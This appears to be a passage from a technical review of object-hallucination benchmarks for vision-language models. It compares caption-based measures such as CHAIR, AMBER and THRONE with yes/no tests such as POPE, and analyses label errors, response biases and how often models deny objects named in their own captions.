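AMBER supports the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues selected 1,004 photographs with clear content from COCO's unlabelled test images and from Unsplash, a photo-sharing site, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. People labelled 337 kinds of object, including background such as carpets and floors, and listed absent objects that a model might plausibly hallucinate in each image. Each model received the prompt "Describe this image." and 14,216 yes/no questions about the same images: 4,924 on the existence of objects, 7,628 on attributes such as colour and number, and 1,664 on whether two objects touch.

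The table lists the nine models from best to worst CHAIR score. F1 covers all the yes/no questions. The last column covers only the existence questions, all of which are about absent objects.

| Model | CHAIR (lower is better) | Cover | Yes/no F1 | Absent objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 87.4 | 89.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 84.9 | 83.5% |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 72.3 | 73.3% |
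| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 74.7 | 71.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8 | 52.2 | 81.7 | 80.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6 | 52.0 | 78.5 | 80.4% |
| LLaVA | 11.5 | 51.0 | 32.7 | 4.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 66.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 9.4% |

From these figures, the rank correlation between low CHAIR and high F1 is 0.83. It is 0.80 with the existence questions alone, which are closer to POPE. But a model that always answered "No" would get every existence question right.

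AMBER's coefficient of 0.83 and THRONE's of 0.2 conflict less than the gap between them suggests. The 95% interval for AMBER's coefficient is about 0.38 to 0.96, which overlaps with THRONE's interval. A standard test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.07, but it assumes the studies are independent, and at least four models appear in both.

The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. In AMBER, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL lead on both tasks, and three early models from 2023 trail on both. These five account for the high correlation. Among the four in the middle, the order almost reverses, with a rank correlation of −0.8. CogVLM has the best captions of the four and the worst F1, while InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 have the worst captions and the best F1. Four models chosen after the fact are weak evidence, but they show how both results can hold. Models that are much stronger overall do better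 on both tasks, but among models of similar strength, a good caption score does not reliably predict good yes/no answers.

Changes within a single family of models fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of two models. The larger MiniGPT-4 had slightly worse captions (CHAIR rose from 13.6 to 14.3) but better answers (F1 rose from 64.7 to 66.7). The larger LLaVA-1.5 had better captions (CHAIR fell from 7.8 to 7.0) but worse answers (F1 fell from 74.7 to 73.1). They also tested MiniGPT-v2 before and after its last stage of training, which added conversational instructions. CHAIR improved from 35.0 to 32.8, but F1 dropped from 16.6 to 10.8. These differences are small, whereas the bigger step from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 greatly improved both scores.

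Another reason for the clash is that caption tests can themselves rank the same models differently. On THRONE, 18.3% of the objects that MiniGPT-4 asserted were absent from the images, compared with 31.9% for LLaVA-1.5. On AMBER the order is reversed, with 13.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 7.8% for LLaVA-1.5. The two benchmarks used different photographs and vocabularies, and only THRONE's prompt asked for detail, which affects caption length. A low correlation between a caption test and a yes/no test therefore doesn't have to mean that the tasks draw on different abilities.

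### Which task produces more hallucinations?

Wang and colleagues remark that models hallucinate more in the discriminative task than in the generative one. In LLaVA-1.5's results, 7.8% of the objects in its captions were absent from the image, and it wrongly affirmed 28.5% of the absent objects it was asked about. These percentages seem to support the remark, but they have different denominators, as those of CHAIR and POPE do. The second also depends on which absent objects the annotators listed, so a harder list would raise it without changing the first.

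AMBER's Cog measure allows a fairer comparison. It is the share of objects in a caption that come from the same list of plausible but absent objects, and for LLaVA-1.5 it is 4.2%. There are 4.9 existence questions per image on average, so a 28.5% error rate means about 1.4 false "Yes" answers per image. A caption with a Cog of 4.2% would have to mention about 33 objects to include that many from the list, far more than LLaVA-1.5 normally names. The remark is therefore probably right for these objects. A GPT-4V caption would have to mention only about 20 objects, so the gap is smaller and less certain.

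POPE-C gives the same kind of comparison for all 80 COCO categories, but it is easy to misread. When Kaul and colleagues replaced POPE with POPE-C, precision fell for every model, in many cases drastically, and they infer that POPE severely underestimates discriminative hallucination. But LLaVA-1.5 affirmed a smaller share of absent objects on POPE-C than on POPE, even though its precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%.

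The explanation is the proportion of questions about objects that are present. POPE fixes it at one half, but in POPE-C it depends on how many of the 80 categories a photograph shows. The table gives the number of "Yes" answers per photograph, calculated from the published precision and recall on the assumption that each photograph shows three categories, a typical number for COCO.

| LLaVA-1.5 | POPE | POPE-C |
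|---|---|---|
| Questions about present objects | 3 | 3 |
| Questions about absent objects | 3 | 77 |
| Correct "Yes" answers | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| False "Yes" answers | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Precision | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Absent objects affirmed | 20% | 2.3% |

If the average were 3.5 categories instead of three, the last figure would be 2.8%. Either way, the error rate per absent object is much lower in POPE-C, because most of the added questions are easy, asking about objects that don't fit the scene. But POPE-C has about 25 times as many questions about absent objects, so the number of false "Yes" answers still triples. POPE therefore understates how many absent objects a model would affirm if asked about all of them, and overstates how likely it is to affirm any one of them.

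The choice of objects distorts caption scores in the same way. When Kaul and colleagues rescored the same descriptions on only the images and categories that POPE would have used, scores rose by an average of 10.9 points. LLaVA-1.5's average precision rose from 69.9% to 86.2% because the evaluation excluded most of the objects it had hallucinated.

THRONE and POPE-C both cover all 80 categories, so their results can be put on one scale. The last column again assumes three categories per photograph. It also assumes that the POPE-C percentages are totals over all questions.

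| Model and task | Present objects asserted | False share of assertions | Absent objects asserted per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3, captions | 65.2% | 19.5% | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.3, answers | 99.2% | 92.3% | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 61.0% | 31.9% | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, answers | 85.7% | 41.3% | 1.8 |

By this count, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated about twice as many objects in its answers as in its captions, a ratio that doesn't depend on the assumed number of categories. It also affirmed far more of the objects that were present than it mentioned in its captions. Different thresholds would produce roughly this pattern, with captions requiring more evidence (c of about 1.0) than answers (about 0.5). Sensitivity also differs somewhat, with a d′ of about 2.6 for captions and 3.1 for answers. Part of that gap may arise because a caption can leave out an object that the model detected, which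 lowers the hit rate.

The table also shows why caption and yes/no results appear anti-correlated across the two LLaVA versions. The number of absent objects affirmed in answers fell from about 36 per photograph to fewer than two, while the number in captions rose from 0.5 to 0.9. A ranking shows only that these changes went in opposite directions, but the first is much larger and comes mostly from the loss of an extreme yes bias.

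### Hal-Eval: judging whole captions

The yes/no questions in a comparison can cover a whole caption rather than a single object. In *Hal-Eval*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) always asked models, "Does the description in the caption accurately reflect the content of the image?" They used 5,000 COCO images and 5,000 images from the web, each with a correct caption, and had GPT-4 insert an error into each caption. The error was a false object, attribute or relation, or an "event", meaning an invented object with a story around it, such as a kangaroo hopping near some zebras and looking for food.

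For the generative half, six models described the same images, once briefly and once at length. A version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained to spot hallucinations then judged each description. The COCO images give two rankings of the models, one by how often they recognised false objects in a caption and one by how often their own descriptions were free of hallucinations. The correlation between these rankings is about 0.5 for both short and long descriptions. This is compatible with both earlier results, because there were only six models and four of them were close to guessing on the yes/no questions.

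InstructBLIP shows the largest discrepancy. Its short descriptions were free of hallucinations 89.1% of the time, second only to GPT-4V. But when asked about captions with and without false objects, it answered "Yes" 98% of the time, so it accepted nearly every caption that contained an error. Yet it had the highest F1 score of the five models in the original POPE test. It could evidently reject many absent objects when asked about them one at a time, but not a false caption that was mostly correct. A model's performance can therefore differ even between yes/no tests, depending on what it has to judge.

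Jiang and colleagues mainly contrast types of error. Averaged over the models, F1 on the yes/no questions was highest for events, at 54.3, compared with 51.8 to 52.8 for the other types. In long descriptions, however, events made up 41% of the hallucinations, slightly more than objects at 38%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that yes/no questions are a poor guide to how often a model invents events. An invented event is easier for a model to reject because it has several details to check against the image, but models still invent events when they write descriptions.

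The idea is plausible, but the F1 scores are weak evidence for it. The gap is 1.5 points. A bias toward answering yes also raises F1 so much here that InstructBLIP scores 66.5 on false objects with 50.0% accuracy, while LLaVA-1.5 scores 48.5 with 62.2% accuracy. The 41% is also a share of all hallucinations, not the chance that a given description contains an invented event. The two figures therefore don't show how much the tasks differ.

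Results can also differ between closed question formats, even though all of them count as discriminative. In *REVAL*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models and found that some, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did over 20% better on multiple-choice questions about what an image shows than on true/false ones. The correlation between caption and question rankings therefore depends on which questions the tester picks.

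### Errors in the tests

Scoring errors weaken any correlation between two tests because they add differences in scores that don't reflect differences between the models. CHAIR's errors come mainly from matching words. It counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair. It also counts things a caption mentions without saying they are in the image, such as the "customers" and "shoppers" who would find a fruit stall inviting.

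Kaul and colleagues checked CHAIR's and THRONE's judgements by hand on 165 descriptions. The two metrics agreed completely on about 70% of all descriptions, and where they agreed, only 2.5% of their judgements were wrong. Where they disagreed, 23.3% of CHAIR's judgements were wrong, compared with 8.0% of THRONE's. Overall, CHAIR was right 91% of the time and THRONE 96%. Most of THRONE's errors came from mismatches with COCO's definitions. For instance, COCO counts computer monitors as televisions, but THRONE's judging models didn't.

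A scoring error rate of 9% may be tolerable for a model like LLaVA-1.5, since about 30% of the objects it asserts are absent. It is a serious problem for recent models, for which Hsu and colleagues found hallucination rates of 5.7% to 8.9% after removing mentions that don't assert anything. Without that step, there could be as many scoring errors as hallucinations.

AMBER also uses software to extract objects from captions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes similar mistakes, such as reading the colour orange as a fruit or finding "water" in "water bottle". Jiang and colleagues compared several caption measures with the judgements of 15 people on 50 COCO images. They found a correlation of only 0.18 for CHAIR, against 0.47 for their own trained judge. CHAIR's figure understates its accuracy on objects, because the people looked for hallucinations of every kind and CHAIR covers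 only objects.

POPE's reference answers may also be wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all 500 POPE images in *RePOPE*, with two people agreeing on each label. Of the questions with the answer "Yes" according to COCO, 9.3% were about an object that wasn't there and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the "No" questions, 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous. These errors mostly involved objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass. They were rarer for the random questions (0.3%) than for the popular (2.6%) and adversarial ones (2.2%), because an object that fits the scene is more likely to be there unnoticed.

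Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and retested 17 models. The rank correlation between the old and new F1 scores was 0.00. InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

The old labels favoured models that readily say "Yes". If COCO lists an object that isn't there, a model that correctly answers "No" loses recall, while a model that answers "Yes" gets credit for a hallucination. The old labels gave PaliGemma2-3B, one of the most cautious models, a recall of 79.7%. The corrected labels raised this to 90.1% and moved the model from fourteenth place to fourth. On the random questions, the corrections almost doubled the number of false "Yes" answers for most models.

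So a POPE ranking can fail to correlate even with a corrected version of itself. This makes THRONE's coefficient of 0.2 less surprising, but label errors probably don't fully explain that low correlation. The 17 models had similar F1 scores on the original labels, between 85.7 and 90.1, so small corrections could reorder them. THRONE tested a more varied group, in which the two LLaVA versions alone were 13 points apart.

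Missing labels matter more in tests that cover every category. If the 0.3% error rate on random "No" questions applied to all 77 absent categories, about one photograph in four would contain an object that COCO doesn't list. This estimate depends on only a handful of questions, but *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that missing objects were the main kind of error in Pascal VOC, another widely used set of labelled photographs, particularly among small objects. A model that correctly reports a small object the annotators missed will seem to hallucinate. Missing labels are too rare to explain all of the 1.8 absent objects per photograph that LLaVA-1.5 affirmed, but they may account for a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

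*Measuring the Measurers* (2024), an assessment of hallucination benchmarks, found that closed questions introduce response biases, such as a preference for "Yes", and that caption scores vary considerably with the prompt. Its own benchmark avoids both formats by using open questions about the image.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The more recent results suggest that yes/no answers have improved more consistently than captions. In *SAVAA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AMBER on three newer models before applying their own method for reducing hallucinations. The table compares these baseline results with those of LLaVA-1.5 from the original study. Hal is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

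| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Yes/no F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.8 | 63.9 | 49.2 | 88.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.5 | 74.2 | 62.2 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.7 | 73.6 | 59.2 | 91.7 |

F1 rose by 14 to 17 points in the newer models, while CHAIR hardly changed. However, the newer models describe images differently from LLaVA-1.5. Qwen3-VL mentions 74% of the labelled objects, compared with 51% for LLaVA-1.5, so at the same CHAIR its captions contain roughly 40% more objects, both correct and false. This is why the share of captions with an error rose from 36% to 59%. Qwen3-VL is therefore worse for producing error-free captions, but better for finding out what is in the picture. Adding the three newer models to AMBER's original nine lowers the rank correlation between captions and answers from 0.83 to about 0.65.

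This comparison combines results from different laboratories, and settings such as the maximum length of a caption affect the scores. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, stops AMBER captions after 128 tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues did not cut them off. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* also warns against equating AMBER's CHAIR with the COCO version, since the two use different vocabularies. The results do look different on COCO, where Hsu and colleagues found far fewer false objects in the captions of newer models than in those of LLaVA-1.5. AMBER's longer list of objects includes carpets, floors and other background, which gives detailed captions more chances to be wrong and annotators more chances to miss something. The claim that captions have not improved therefore holds for AMBER's measure but not for COCO's.

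Progress on yes/no questions isn't uniform either. On POPE's adversarial questions, with the original labels, InstructBLIP wrongly answered "Yes" for about 45% of absent objects in 2023. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests, InternVL2.5-78B did so for 7.5% and PaliGemma2-3B for 4.3%. But the rate was 24% for InternVL2.5-26B and 34% for a variant of it trained further on preferences between responses. That variant also answered "Yes" for 95.9% of the objects that were present, the highest rate of all 17 models, so its threshold seems to have shifted towards "Yes".

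Human judgements would avoid many of the scoring errors, but few studies collect them for both tasks. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had three annotators mark the hallucinated passages in each of 18,400 free-form answers from five models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Their dataset has no matching yes/no questions, so it can't show whether the models would have confirmed or denied what they had written.

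## Asking a model about the objects in its own captions

Benchmark rankings compare averages, and the captions and questions behind them mostly concern different objects. A more direct test is to ask a model about each object it mentioned in a caption, using the same image. Researchers have run this test several times since 2023, with results ranging from almost no contradictions to a model answering "no" about most of the objects it had hallucinated.

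### An early check that found near-perfect agreement

Li and colleagues ran the test on two models to see whether POPE answers reflect what a model perceives. They left out the other three models in their study because those answered "Yes" to almost everything.

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that the model denied | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Denied objects that its captions mention | 0 | 5 |
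| Objects that its captions mention | 664 | 1,034 |
| Mentioned objects that it affirmed | 664 | 961 |

They concluded that the answers match the captions closely and that POPE is therefore reliable.

Short captions made agreement easy. InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words. If they describe POPE's 500 images, each mentions 1.3 objects on average, presumably the most obvious ones, and even a weak model would seldom answer "no" when asked about those. MiniGPT-4's captions averaged 25 words with one prompt and 116 with another, and Li and colleagues don't specify which prompt they used. Leaving out the models with a yes bias was reasonable, but it limited the check to two models, neither of which is LLaVA.

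The counts for MiniGPT-4 are also inconsistent. The model did not affirm 73 of the objects in its captions (1,034 − 961), yet only five of the objects it denied appear in those captions. For the other 68, its replies may have contained neither "Yes" nor "No", a problem the paper lists among its limitations. Or the two counts may come from different sets of questions.

A model's answers can agree perfectly with its captions and still be wrong. About 2.6% of the objects in InstructBLIP's captions are absent from the images, which would be about 17 of the 664. The model affirmed all 664, so it repeated these errors in its answers. The check also doesn't cover objects that a model affirms but doesn't mention in its captions. InstructBLIP gave about 670 false "Yes" answers to POPE's adversarial questions. If its captions contain only about 17 absent objects, nearly all of those answers were answer-only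 hallucinations.

### LLaVA-1.5 and its false objects

Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B write captions for 500 COCO images, then asked it only about the objects that a caption mentioned but the image didn't contain. If the model answered "No", they deleted the object from the caption. CHAIR_S fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and CHAIR_I fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. They take this improvement as evidence that the model can check its own captions but doesn't do so while writing.

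The same figures show how often the check failed. Suppose the captions contain 100 mentions of objects, 14.3 of them false, and the model denies d of the false ones. Deleting these leaves 14.3 − d false mentions out of 100 − d, so

(14.3 − d) / (100 − d) = 0.093

which gives d ≈ 5.5. The model therefore denied about 39% of its false mentions and reaffirmed about 61%. Of the captions with at least one false object, only 27% (13 of 49) became free of them. The clock from the same paper, which LLaVA-1.5 described and then denied, is an example of the less common outcome.

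Chen and colleagues didn't ask about objects that were present, so their experiment couldn't measure how many correctly named objects the check would remove. Even a model that answered "No" to every question would have reduced both CHAIR scores to zero.

### Why a reliable "No" can miss most false objects

Han and colleagues checked both kinds of answer by hand. They extracted claims from the detailed responses of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, turned them into yes/no questions, and asked the model each question with only the image. They then judged 100 answers per model. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5; the results for LLaVA-NeXT were similar.

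| Type of claim | "No" was right | "Yes" was right |
|---|---|---|
| An object exists | 94% | 97% |
| An object has an attribute, such as a colour | 80% | 82% |
| Two objects stand in a relation | 77% | 74% |

The 100 answers fall into six groups, so each percentage comes from about 17 answers on average. Objects have a fairly large advantage over attributes and relations, but the exact figures are uncertain.

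The model is right in 94% of its "No" answers, but it also reaffirms 61% of its false objects. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. A model that seldom says "No" can be right nearly every time it does and still miss most of the errors. The following table applies both figures to 1,000 mentions, using the hallucination rate that Chen and colleagues found.

| | Answer "No" | Answer "Yes" | Total |
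|---|---|---|---|
| Absent objects | 55 | 88 | 143 |
| Present objects | 4 | 853 | 857 |

Only about 4 of the 59 "No" answers are wrong, but 88 of the 143 absent objects get a "Yes".

The 97% for "Yes" is harder to reconcile with this table, where "Yes" is right only 91% of the time. To reach 97% at the same hallucination rate, the model would have to answer "No" for about 82% of its hallucinated objects instead of 39%. The small sample could explain the difference. Han and colleagues also judged the images by eye, whereas Chen and colleagues used a fixed set of labels, which counts any unlabelled object as a hallucination even if it is visible. The two figures would be consistent if only about 5% of the objects in the hand-checked sample were absent from the images.

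### Larger counts for the same model

Two other studies asked about both present and absent objects. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) asked models once about each object in their captions for 1,000 COCO images and 160 AMBER images, showing them only the image and the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B denied 62% of the absent objects in its captions on COCO and 58% on AMBER. Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model, denied 62% and 44%. These two models and two others, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, wrongly denied between 1% and 9% of the present objects in their captions.

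The probability of "Yes" is more informative than the answer alone. In a random pair of objects from LLaVA-1.5's COCO captions, one present in its image and one absent, the present object has the higher probability of "Yes" 90% of the time. For Qwen3-VL, it does 94% of the time. But the absent objects that the models reaffirm overlap in probability with the present ones, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly.

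Long, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *VOPE*, asked eight models about the objects in their captions for 5,000 COCO images. They published three percentages for each model, from which one can work out all the outcomes. LLaVA-1.5, for example, denied 13.6% of the objects in its captions. Of the objects it denied, 19.3% were present, and of those it affirmed, 21.2% were absent. Out of 100 captioned objects, this gives:

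| LLaVA-1.5 | Answer "No" | Answer "Yes" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent objects | 11.0 | 18.3 | 29.3 |
| Present objects | 2.6 | 68.1 | 70.7 |

The model therefore answered "no" for 37% of the false objects in its captions, close to the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported but far below Wang and Lai's 62%.

Different captions are unlikely to explain this gap. On 500 COCO images, Wang and Lai measured a CHAIR_S of 50.0% and a CHAIR_I of 14.0% for LLaVA-1.5, almost the same as in the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Differences in counting can't explain the gap either. CHAIR_I counts an object each time the caption repeats it, whereas Wang and Lai count it once, but repetition doesn't affect CHAIR_S. Wang and Lai's faulty captions contained 1.7 false objects on average. If the model had denied each of these with a probability of 62%, at least 44% of the faulty captions should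 have become free of errors, compared with 27% in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

The questions are a more likely cause. Wang and Lai asked about objects "in this image", and the other two studies about objects "in the image". They also asked about the COCO category rather than the word in the caption. If a caption mentions a table, the question may be about a dining table, and the model can correctly answer "No" without contradicting itself. Finally, they counted a denial whenever the model gave "No" a higher probability than "Yes", instead of having it write a reply. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

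### Newer models also deny objects that are there

The same calculation for all eight models that Long and colleagues tested shows how the newer ones differ from LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Captioned objects that are absent | Absent ones denied | Present ones denied | "No" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 16% | 17% | 1.0% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 | 16% | 29% | 1.1% | 83% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29% | 37% | 3.7% | 81% |
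| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 15% | 43% | 2.9% | 72% |
| InternVL3.5 | 18% | 44% | 6.2% | 61% |
| InternVL2.5 | 18% | 44% | 5.8% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL | 18% | 57% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15% | 58% | 7.8% | 56% |

Models that answer "No" about more of the false objects in their captions also answer "No" about more of the real ones. In signal detection terms, all eight models have similar sensitivity (d′ between 1.4 and 1.7), but their criterion (c) ranges from −1.6 for Llama 3.2 Vision to −0.6 for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL therefore rejects three times as many of its false objects as Llama 3.2 Vision mainly because it answers "No" more readily. The comparison is approximate because each model was asked about its own captions, which contain different objects.

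All eight values of d′ are low compared with the 2.2 that LLaVA-1.5 reached on POPE. This makes sense, because an absent object that ends up in a caption is usually a difficult case that fits the scene or resembles something in the image.

When a model's caption includes an object but its answer about that object is "No", one of them must be wrong. The last column shows how often the answer is the one to trust. It is right in 81% of these cases for LLaVA-1.5, but in only 63% for Qwen3-VL and 56% for Qwen2.5-VL, the last of which is little better than chance. In one example from Long and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL's caption included a few books on a windowsill. When asked whether there was a book in the image, the model replied that no book was visible, although the books were there. Treating every "No" as a correction would have removed these books from an accurate description.

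Label errors probably make the newer models' answers look worse than they are. Neuhaus and Hein found that COCO's labels were wrong for 9.3% of POPE's "Yes" questions, and Qwen3-VL denied only 7.1% of the objects labeled as present, so such errors could account for many of its denials. Long and colleagues also tested captions for another set of photographs, using an object detector to decide which objects were present. There, Qwen3-VL's "No" was right 86% of the time and InternVL3.5's 78%. Both the images and the labels changed, so it's unclear which made the difference.

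Long and colleagues developed their test mainly for stories, where a model may invent objects on purpose. If the model mentions an absent object but later denies that it is in the image, they classify the object as imagination, not hallucination. In a caption, the same combination is a caption-only hallucination. When they asked for a story about each image, Qwen3-VL denied 82% of the absent objects it had mentioned, compared with 57% for captions. LLaVA-1.5 denied 39%, barely more than its 37% for captions, so it still answered that most of the objects it had invented were present.

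But Qwen3-VL also denied 16% of the objects that were mentioned in its stories and present in the image, compared with 7% for its captions. This may be because stories mention less conspicuous objects, or because the story remained in the conversation and influenced the answer. Long and colleagues don't state whether they started a new conversation for the questions.

### Denials that don't contradict the caption

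Some of the apparent contradictions come from errors in the software that finds objects in captions. Wang and Lai examined the 440 hallucinations that the CHAIR software counted in Qwen3-VL's captions for 500 COCO images, and found that 127 of them (29%) were miscounts. The software had counted the colour orange as a fruit, "seated" and "tied" as objects, and phrases such as "no dog" as mentions of a dog. For LLaVA-1.5, only 9 of 431 were miscounts of these kinds.

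A model that describes an orange wall and then denies that there is an orange is correct both times. If Qwen3-VL denied all of the miscounted objects and they were as common in the images behind the 62% figure, it would have denied only about 47% of its real hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5's figure would hardly change. LLaVA-1.5, the older model, may therefore deny a considerably larger share of its real hallucinations than Qwen3-VL does, even though the two appear tied on COCO.

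Hedged mentions cause a similar problem. One of Qwen3-VL's captions described a small black appliance as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". Wang and Lai list the toaster as a hallucination because COCO has no label for one in that image. But Hsu and colleagues wouldn't count this as an assertion, so a "No" to a question about a toaster wouldn't contradict it. None of the contradiction counts excludes hedged mentions. Hedges may matter more for newer models because their captions are longer. Qwen3-VL's averaged 402 tokens in these tests, compared with 118 for LLaVA-1.5.

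### Asking with and without the caption

Text that leads a model to mention an object that isn't in the image might also lead it to say the object is there when asked. Wang and Lai tested this by asking each question twice, once with only the image and once with the caption included up to the object's first mention. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 COCO images and 1,004 AMBER images.

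Including the caption in the conversation made the models more likely to affirm its false objects. The share of false objects they affirmed rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, while the share of present objects they affirmed changed by at most 2 points. The models still denied most of the false objects they had denied without the caption, but 14% to 24% of those answers changed to "Yes".

Wang and Lai infer that the text already written isn't the main reason why models mention objects they would deny. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the models still had to answer a question, and the question itself may have weakened the caption's effect. A question lets a model answer "No", an option it doesn't have while writing a caption.

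*Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) removes the caption, prompts the model to name exactly one object in the image, and reads off the probability of the object being checked. This separates real objects from hallucinated ones better than the probability of the same word in the caption. The prompt doesn't name the object, so the improvement can't come from mentioning it. This suggests that checking without the previous text helps in itself. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also found that responses were more accurate when captioned objects were turned into separate statements for the model to judge.

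Models' yes/no answers are less reliable for objects mentioned late in their captions. For all four models that Wang and Lai tested, the probability of "Yes" separated present from absent objects less well in the last fifth of the mentions than in the first. A threshold that rejected 35% of all captioned objects wrongly rejected 5% to 18% of the real objects in the first fifth and 30% to 50% in the last. Accumulated text can't have caused this, since the models saw only the image and the question. Captions probably begin with the obvious objects and get to small or unclear ones later. Hallucinations may therefore increase towards the end of a caption both because there is more previous text and because the objects are harder.

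### How much of the disagreement is chance?

None of these studies has the baseline that a fair test needs, which is the disagreement between two captions or between two answers.

Random sampling can't explain Wang and Lai's results. Their models always wrote the most probable token, and they took the more probable of "Yes" and "No" as the answer, so repeating the procedure should give the same contradictions. Sampling seems to matter in Long and colleagues' experiment. When they had LLaVA-1.5 always take the most probable token, the share of captioned objects that it denied fell from 13.6% to 7.2%. Per 100 captioned objects, denials of absent objects fell from 11.0 to 6.0, and denials of present objects fell from 2.6 to 1.2.

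Chance may therefore explain about half of the contradictions in their main test. A random choice can put an improbable object into a caption, which the model then denies, or produce an improbable "No" about an object that is there. Without this randomness, LLaVA-1.5 denied only 25% of its false objects. Estimates of that share for this model now range from 25% to 62%.

Even when the model always takes the most probable token, its answers can change with the wording of the question. Long and colleagues also asked whether each object was "physically depicted in the provided image", which means nearly the same as their original question. LLaVA-1.5 denied 30.6% of the objects in its captions, up from 13.6% with the original wording. If the captions were the same, at least 17 objects in 100 got different answers to the two questions, so the answers disagreed with each other more often than the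 original answers disagreed with the captions.

No comparable counts of captions against answers exist for proprietary models such as GPT-5.5. The closest results concern contradictions among yes/no answers. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gave models statements about images, along with the negation of each statement. A model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to both. Guessing would produce a contradiction in 50% of the pairs, and always giving the same answer would produce one in 100%.

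On three tests of this kind, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted themselves in fewer than 10% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87%, despite doing well on the benchmark as a whole, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer every time. The tests don't concern objects in captions, so they can't supply the missing baseline. But they show that the most capable models can be fairly consistent in yes/no answers, and that a model with a good overall score can still be inconsistent.

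### How common each outcome is

For LLaVA-1.5, one can estimate how often each combination of caption and answer occurs. According to Kaul and colleagues, the model mentions about 0.9 absent objects per COCO photograph in its captions and affirms about 1.8 when asked about all 80 categories. Estimating how many it both mentions and affirms also requires the share of mentioned absent objects that it denies when asked. The table uses two estimates of this share, one from Chen and colleagues and a higher one from Wang and Lai, and assumes 77 absent categories per photograph.

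| Outcome for absent objects | If the model denies 39% | If the model denies 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Caption-only hallucination | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Answer-only hallucination | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Double hallucination | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Answer-only hallucinations are about three times as common as caption-only ones by either estimate, so yes/no answers can correct many captions and still produce more false objects overall when the questions cover every category. Studies that start from the caption can't find answer-only hallucinations, because they ask only about objects the caption mentions.

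Nevertheless, a simple difference in thresholds cannot explain how common caption-only hallucinations are. Even with some noise, it would make them only about one in twelve of the false objects in captions, but they make up between a third and two thirds.

The two tasks also share many of their errors. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for about 2.3% of all absent objects, but for between 38% and 61% of the absent objects it had mentioned in a caption. If errors in the two tasks were independent, it would have answered no for nearly all of the objects it hallucinated in captions. Something common to both tasks, such as a misleading shape in the image or a learned association between kitchens and clocks, must cause a large share of these hallucinations.

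For objects present in the image, the estimate combines the share the model mentions in captions (61%), the share it affirms when asked (86%), and the share of captioned objects it denied in the test by Long and colleagues (3.7%).

| Outcome for present objects | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct recognition | 59% |
| Omission only | 27% |
| Denial only | 2% |
| Omission and denial | 12% |

The share of objects that captions omit depends on what counts as a mention. Wang and Lai found that LLaVA-1.5's captions covered 80% of the objects in COCO images, rather than 61%. With their figure, the share of present objects that the caption omits but the model confirms when asked falls from 27% to about 9%. The model still rarely denies objects it has captioned (3%), and it still misses 11% in both tasks.

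## Changing the yes/no question

The contradiction counts use a model's yes/no answers to check its captions, which works only if the answers depend on the image. For several models from 2023, the answers hardly depended on the image, and the captions were far more reliable.

### Models that almost always answered "Yes"

Li and colleagues tested five models on POPE. Three of them answered "Yes" to 95–100% of the questions, although "Yes" was correct for only half. The table shows the share of absent objects that each model said were present, calculated from its yes rate and recall.

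| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| LLaVA | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% |
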